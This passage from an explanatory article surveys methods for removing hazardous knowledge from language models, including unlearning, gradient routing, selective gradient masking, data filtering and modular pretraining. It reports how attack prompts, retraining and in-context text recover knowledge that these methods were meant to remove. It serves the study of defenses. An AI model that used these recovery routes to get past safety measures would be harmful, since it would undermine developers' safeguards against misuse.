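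The surviving vectors can still contribute to answers. The better evidence for this is that attack prompts recovered almost nothing once the researchers had damaged the vectors themselves. Activation measurements are weaker evidence. For ten concepts in Llama, the vectors' average activation fell from 2.50 to 2.14 after unlearning with gradient difference and to 1.42 after DPO, and five of six kinds of attack prompt raised it again. But the same attacks raised it by similar amounts in the unaltered model, so the rise does not specifically indicate recovered knowledge.

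But those ten concepts had unusually specific vectors, and the whole benchmark is skewed toward concepts that are easy to locate. Hong and colleagues found 285 usable vectors among about 700,000. Less common knowledge may have no such vector.

### Editing the lookup or the output

Concept vectors are easy to notice because they push the output towards particular words. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the components with the most direct effect on the output are often the wrong ones to edit. They build on work by Geva and colleagues, who found that MLP layers first look up facts about a subject and later components extract the one that answers the question. Causal tracing tends to select the extraction components. If an edit changes only those, the model still looks up the old fact, and a question in another format may retrieve it through other components.

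To test this, they used a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football, and three models: Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations. The MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest became the lookup group.
2. They selected comparison groups with the same number of weights, using causal tracing, a related output-based method, and random choice.
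3. They fine-tuned one group at a time until the model gave a wrong sport for 16 or 64 chosen athletes, while also training it to keep its other knowledge.
4. They tested the edited models with multiple-choice questions, then retrained them on the true sports of half the chosen athletes and tested them on the other half.

Models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions more often than models edited with the other approaches, by a margin of more than 40 percent. Retraining these models recovered about 20 percent of the forgotten information, compared with up to 63 percent after edits guided by causal tracing. Consistent with this, probes could still decode the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing.

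The relearning result comes only from this one task and small groups of athletes. On CounterFact facts, retraining recovered little no matter which weights Guo and colleagues had edited, so it could not distinguish the methods. Lookup edits still carried over better to multiple-choice questions.

The evidence that location does not matter only partly conflicts with these findings. Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, since edits based on it often did no better than changing the whole model. It is harder to reconcile their results with Lee and colleagues' finding that true and random regions performed equally well. But Lee measured how well the model suppressed answers, whereas Guo's lookup edits showed their advantage when the question changed format or the model was retrained. Some of the benefit in *LACUNA* likewise appeared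 as fewer leaks after further training.

A simpler explanation for Guo's result could also be the position of the lookup layers. They come before the extraction components, so editing them changes what every later component receives, whether or not they store the fact. Comparing these edits with edits to equally early layers that play no part in the lookup would show whether storage matters or only position. The method would also be harder to apply to hazardous knowledge, because a probe can distinguish three sports, but a laboratory technique has no such short list of possible answers.

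### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Even an unaltered model fails to recall some of what it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the text that originally preceded it, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may state that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, but fail to say which famous band played its first concert there.

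OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. Across models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Such facts resemble silent engrams, but they can be retrieved with a fuller prompt or more reasoning rather than by shining light on particular cells.

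The definitions account for some of the gap. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded once on either of two tasks, but it counted as known only if the model passed all four questions. The study did not alter any models, so it does not measure what knowledge remains after unlearning. It suggests that removal tests should include fuller prompts and let the model reason.

### Why a dangerous subject is harder than a single fact

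Hazardous knowledge overlaps with knowledge that a developer wants to keep, which complicated Li and colleagues' choice of retain set. They had collected ordinary biology and computing text for it, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because training on material close to the target tended to restore what they were trying to remove. The text that would best have preserved useful virology knowledge therefore also weakened the unlearning.

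How much damage this causes depends on how closely the removed subject is tied to others. In a separate test on Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove one subject while trying to keep a related one. When they removed economics, the score on econometrics fell only from 45.6 to 41.2 percent, but when they removed law, the score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3 to 37.0 percent. They expect cybersecurity to be especially difficult, since most of it serves defenders as well as attackers. In biology, they think they could remove some topics, such as the history of weapons programs, without much harm to medical knowledge.

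A model can also infer hazardous information from the knowledge that remains after removal. Deeb and Roger consider removal complete only if a different true answer would have made no predictable difference to the altered weights. They apply this definition only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. In much of science, however, general principles narrow down the answer to a specific question, and developers want to preserve those principles. Calderon and colleagues found that models can sometimes answer correctly after reasoning even when they failed to reproduce the fact in its original context. Deleting a stored answer will not stop a model that can work it out, and models that reason better need fewer stored facts to do so.

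Some dangerous capabilities are skills rather than facts. At least 598 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions require a model to review pieces of code or interpret network data, and a good programmer could answer some of them without having memorized anything about attacks. A skill has no single subject, relation and answer that an editing method could change. It is also hard to test whether a skill has been removed, because retraining a model on some examples of the skill can teach it the rest. Deeb and Roger give this as the reason their test does not cover capabilities such as coding. WMDP's separate questions also do not measure whether a model could guide someone through a long project.

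### Comparing the four answers

The compact-site answer fits this evidence worst. If it were right, a small edit in the right place would remove the knowledge, harm nothing else and force the model to relearn what it lost from scratch. RMU changed only three layers, but it damaged the model's knowledge of virology, and retraining brought back facts that were not in the retraining data. Even when a concept had an easily identified vector, destroying that vector left much of the model's knowledge of the concept in place.

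What survived in Hong and colleagues' experiment could have been stored at redundant sites or spread across many weights that each contribute part of the answer. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

The view that facts are stored as overlapping traces correctly predicts that removing one subject damages knowledge of neighboring subjects most, and that removed facts return quickly. It also predicts that it matters little which part of the network is edited. Guo and colleagues' results for facts about athletes count against this last prediction, but the researchers did not test removing a whole subject.

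RMU's results match all the predictions of the access-point answer: the edit was small, it mainly harmed subjects close to the target, and retraining on some facts restored others. However, RMU may have created this access point itself, because its loss trains a few early layers to divert hazardous text regardless of how the model stores the knowledge. The match is therefore better evidence about the edit than about the original model. Gradient difference does not train in such a diversion, but Deeb and Roger also recovered the facts it had suppressed, so RMU is not the only method that blocks access.

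Blocking access to knowledge without erasing it is less of a problem in the case Li and colleagues considered, where a company keeps the weights on its own servers and can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model.

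## Giving dangerous knowledge its own weights during training

Before training a model, a developer can choose which weights will hold dangerous knowledge, control training so that the knowledge goes there, and delete those weights at the end. The developer then does not need to search the trained model for that knowledge.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the general technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Like masked training, gradient routing lets each text change only certain weights, so different texts train different parts of the network. The model still uses all its weights to make predictions.

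Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single word, "California", to one of the numbers in the running representation. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number also included words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This spread to related words is useful if a developer can label only some of the dangerous text, but deletion may also remove related knowledge that nobody labelled.

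They then tried the method on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. At first the deletion damaged the whole model. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text.

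After 32 steps of repair on ordinary text and up to 20 steps of retraining on two hazardous passages, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the score hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than those words. However, the 0.18 increase is modest, and retraining on only two passages is a weak attack.

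### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In their main experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer. They then sorted the training text into three groups and treated each differently:

| Label on the text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that training changes |
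|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | All | Reserved weights only |
| Safe | All except the reserved weights, which count as zero | Ordinary weights only |
| None | All | All |

At the end of training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The rule for safe text trains the ordinary weights to work without the reserved ones. Otherwise, the ordinary weights can come to depend on the reserved ones, as happened when Ghosal and colleagues confined repeated stories to chosen neurons.

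The original form of gradient routing blocks the training signal as it travels back through the network, which also distorts the updates to weights that are supposed to learn. Selective gradient masking calculates every update normally and then discards the unwanted ones. The difference was large in the Wikipedia experiment described below, where a model trained with the older method ended at about the level that a model trained on filtered text had reached after a fifth of its training.

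### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They took the labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the text. They labelled a random tenth of the remaining text as safe and left the rest unlabelled.

They compared the result with data filtering, which leaves unwanted text out of training. A weak filter dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

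Because differences in loss are hard to interpret, the team converted them into computing power. They fitted a curve to unfiltered models of several sizes, where C is the amount of computation used in training:

loss = αC^(−β)

The penalty is the share of the unfiltered model's training computation that could be cut before it performed worse than the altered model. A penalty of 95 percent on biology means that the altered model predicts biology text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5 percent of the computation.

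| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on biology (higher is better) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Penalty on culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Retraining steps needed to recover biology | 325 | 350 | 350 |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models spent the freed training steps on more general text.

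Masking removed the most biology, and the gap is large, since 1 percent of the computation is a fifth of 5 percent. It also preserved more of the neighboring sciences than the strict filter, but much less than the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking offers the best trade-off because, at any given level of skill in the neighboring sciences, the masked model knew less biology. But that comparison uses models partway through training, and a developer choosing between the finished models could reasonably prefer the weak filter.

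To test relearning, the team retrained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. A model altered with RMU after training took 50 steps and 13 million tokens of biology. The masked model took 350 steps and 92 million tokens, equal to about two-thirds of the biology in the Wikipedia text.

The filtered models had never trained on the biology articles, so they provide a control that many relearning tests lack. The masked model needed as many steps to relearn biology as the strictly filtered one, which is strong evidence that little biology survived in the ordinary weights. The masked model's weaker general knowledge might have slowed it down, so the team repeated the test against filtered models whose training was stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. The masked model then took about as long as the weakly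 filtered one, but its loss fell faster at first, so some of the biology may have been easier to recover than the rest.

These tests measured loss on text, not answers to dangerous questions, because the models were too small to give useful scores on WMDP.

### Why unlabelled text drifts to the reserved weights

A developer will never label all the dangerous text correctly. The Wikipedia labels already contained errors, since an article on medicine may include a good deal of biology. To introduce errors deliberately, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled.

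With 20 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the model after deletion knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens. The team calls the ratio leakage:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With filtering, leakage is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns from every missed passage in the normal way. Masking kept leakage between 0.5 and 2 percent, even when up to 40 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

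Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Suppose a reserved weight contributes a to the prediction of some fact and an ordinary weight contributes b, and the prediction is right when a + b = 1. Unlabelled text pushes both up equally until the error is gone. If both start at zero, they end at 0.5, and deleting the reserved weight leaves half the fact. But if labelled text has already raised a to 0.9, the remaining error is 0.1. Each weight then rises by 0.05, and deleting the reserved weight leaves 0.05. In a model trained on filtered data, where the filter missed the same unlabelled text, b would have risen to 1.

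The explanation holds only if the reserved weights are active while the model reads unlabelled text. An older design called DEMix runs a separate module for each labelled subject, so unlabelled text never reaches the module for dangerous knowledge. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix.

Shilov and colleagues also measured the updates directly and found that Spanish text without masking changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, as expected from absorption. But the ordinary weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone does not explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

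Spanish is also easy to tell apart from English. Absorption should work less well for a dangerous technique that resembles nothing in the labelled text, because the reserved weights would have no features that respond to it.

### Leaving the text out

Filtering the training data needs no special weights, and researchers have tested it in larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms associated with hazardous biology, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training set. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

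The filtered models scored near chance on hazardous biology questions when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected after training could withstand.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among the four options. For its multiple-choice test, the team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. When unlearning lowers a model's score on the full set, part of the drop may come from losing guessing tricks rather than knowledge.

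The larger drawback of filtering is that it discards useful text. Shilov and colleagues point out that when O'Brien's classifier catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text helped, but no combination of defenses worked against retraining and supplied text together. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to have the same weakness.

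Filtering out single tokens instead of whole documents loses less of the useful training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject. Token filtering harmed biology less for the same loss of medical knowledge. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced performance on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, while document filtering reduced it only to that of a model trained with 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

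A developer can also make a subject harder for a model to learn than if the model had never seen it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on filtered text while repeatedly pushing it away from medical knowledge. It then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as a filtered model to reach the unfiltered model's loss. The filtered model had no medical documents to learn from either, so the slower relearning shows an obstacle to learning rather than a more complete absence of knowledge.

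### A removable part for each subject or source

Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead add a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP layer. A company could then switch on the virology module only for approved users. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A single training run produced about the same results as five filtered models, each of which would have needed its own run.

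When half the text had no labels, the model without a module still predicted the removed subject as well as a standard model that had completed 60 percent of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85 percent. Even the lower figure partly reflects skill at predicting ordinary scientific English, which makes up much of a virology paper. The separation was less strict than in selective gradient masking, since about half of the training batches on sensitive subjects also updated the shared weights.

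Roland and colleagues tested models with up to five billion parameters, and the results were close to those of filtering at every size. But their relearning test used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a larger attack to recover some knowledge even from filtered models.

A different design gives each source of text its own combination of neurons. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons, which were active for every article, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determined which 100 neurons in the pool were active for it.

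This method updates all the active neurons. A fact that appears in only one article tends to be stored in that article's own neurons, because updates from other articles keep disrupting the shared ones. Once the article's own neurons predict the fact, little error remains to train the shared neurons on it. Facts repeated across many articles accumulate in the shared neurons instead.

To make the model forget an article, the team activated the neurons assigned to the most similar article instead of the article's own. The model lost most facts found only in the removed article but kept facts that also appeared in others. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article.

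This suits a copyright claim, but dangerous knowledge usually appears in many sources and so would end up in the shared neurons. A developer would need to treat the whole subject as one source from the start. The team treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source and mixed them into ordinary web text. With the books' neurons turned off, the model relearned the books about as fast as a model that had never been trained on them. A standard model altered with the unlearning method NPO recovered its knowledge of the books within ten steps.

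Ghosal and colleagues mention that a developer could also delete a source's neurons permanently, but the neurons overlap. Any two articles share on average 100 × 100 / 8,000, or 1.25, neurons in each layer, so deleting one article does little harm to another. After n deletions, the share of the pool that remains is

(1 − 100/8,000)ⁿ

This is 53 percent after 50 articles and 8 percent after 200. To remove many articles, a developer would have to leave the neurons in place and stop activating them, which gives no protection once someone has a copy of the weights.

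### The lookup memory named Engram

In January 2026, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek described a design that stores common phrases in a table. They named it Engram. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built it to improve performance, not to remove knowledge. It works in three steps:

1. At each position, a fixed formula converts the last two tokens, and the last three, into row numbers in large tables.
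2. The model fetches the vectors in those rows, whose values it learned in training.
3. A gate compares the vectors with the running representation and scales them by a number between 0 and 1 before adding them. A phrase that does not fit the context has little effect.

The main model had 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the lookup memory. It scored 60.4 percent on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 57.4 percent for a model of the same size without a lookup memory. The gain was larger on a reasoning test, from 50.9 to 55.9 percent.

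Cheng and colleagues then switched off the lookup in the trained model. The model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its performance on factual questions, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the text provided contains the answer. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

The test can't fully support that conclusion. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model had never worked without the table during training, so switching it off may cause disruption as well as remove facts. The good reading scores make a general breakdown unlikely, but the model may have lost some of its ability to recognize names. The gate opens most strongly at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great", and Cheng and colleagues argue that the table saves early layers the work of recognizing them. A model that no longer recognizes a name would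 fail factual questions even if later layers still held the facts. In that case, the table would partly be a way to reach facts stored elsewhere in the model.

Despite its name, the module is not an engram in the biological sense, because the wording of a phrase determines which rows it uses before the model has learned anything, whereas a biological engram forms in cells that were active during a particular experience. The experiment also switched off the whole table, so it did not isolate any one memory. A developer could try deleting only the rows for dangerous phrases, but different phrases can share a row, and a method described in ordinary words may have no distinctive phrase to delete.

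### How this compares with memory in the amygdala

Selective gradient masking resembles the experiments that raised levels of the protein CREB in some cells of the amygdala. In both cases, researchers introduced a bias before learning that determined which of many suitable sites would hold the memory, so they could remove the memory without searching for it.

The comparison fails in part because extra CREB favored certain cells whatever the mouse learned next, whether to fear a tone or to avoid a taste, while the mask depends on the content of the text and can send virology to one place and history to another. Timing also matters differently. Two memories in a mouse share more cells if they form within hours of each other, but knowledge from unlabelled text ends up in the reserved weights because the text resembles the labelled text, not because the model read both at about the same time.

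The mask is also stricter than extra CREB. Whenever the model trains on safe text, its ordinary weights learn to work without the ones reserved for dangerous knowledge. The mouse's remaining cells had no such training before the experimenters killed the others.

### Cost, overlap and existing models

The 5 percent penalty on general knowledge would be expensive in a large training run. Developers who want both a full and a restricted version face another problem, because with its standard settings, Shilov's model had learned biology poorly even before deletion, with a penalty of 85 percent. Looser masking reduced that to 30 percent but made deletion less effective, lowering the penalty on biology afterward from 99 to 88 percent. Roland and colleagues add that leading developers might prefer to avoid their modules because they would complicate production systems.

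The removal methods have been tested only on models much smaller than the ones they would need to protect. The largest model trained with masking had 254 million parameters, and the largest with removable modules had five billion. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

With any of these designs, a developer still has to decide how to label knowledge with both good and bad uses, such as how viruses enter cells. Even with accurate labels, removing one subject does some damage to others, because what a model learns in one subject helps it in others. Shilov's weak filter removed only biology articles, yet the model also became slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

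Masking can also confine only knowledge that a model has not yet learned. Boglioni and colleagues could confine details about invented people to chosen weights in already trained models because those details were new to the models. If a model has already learned virology without masking, that knowledge is spread across its weights, and its developer would have to train a new model from scratch.
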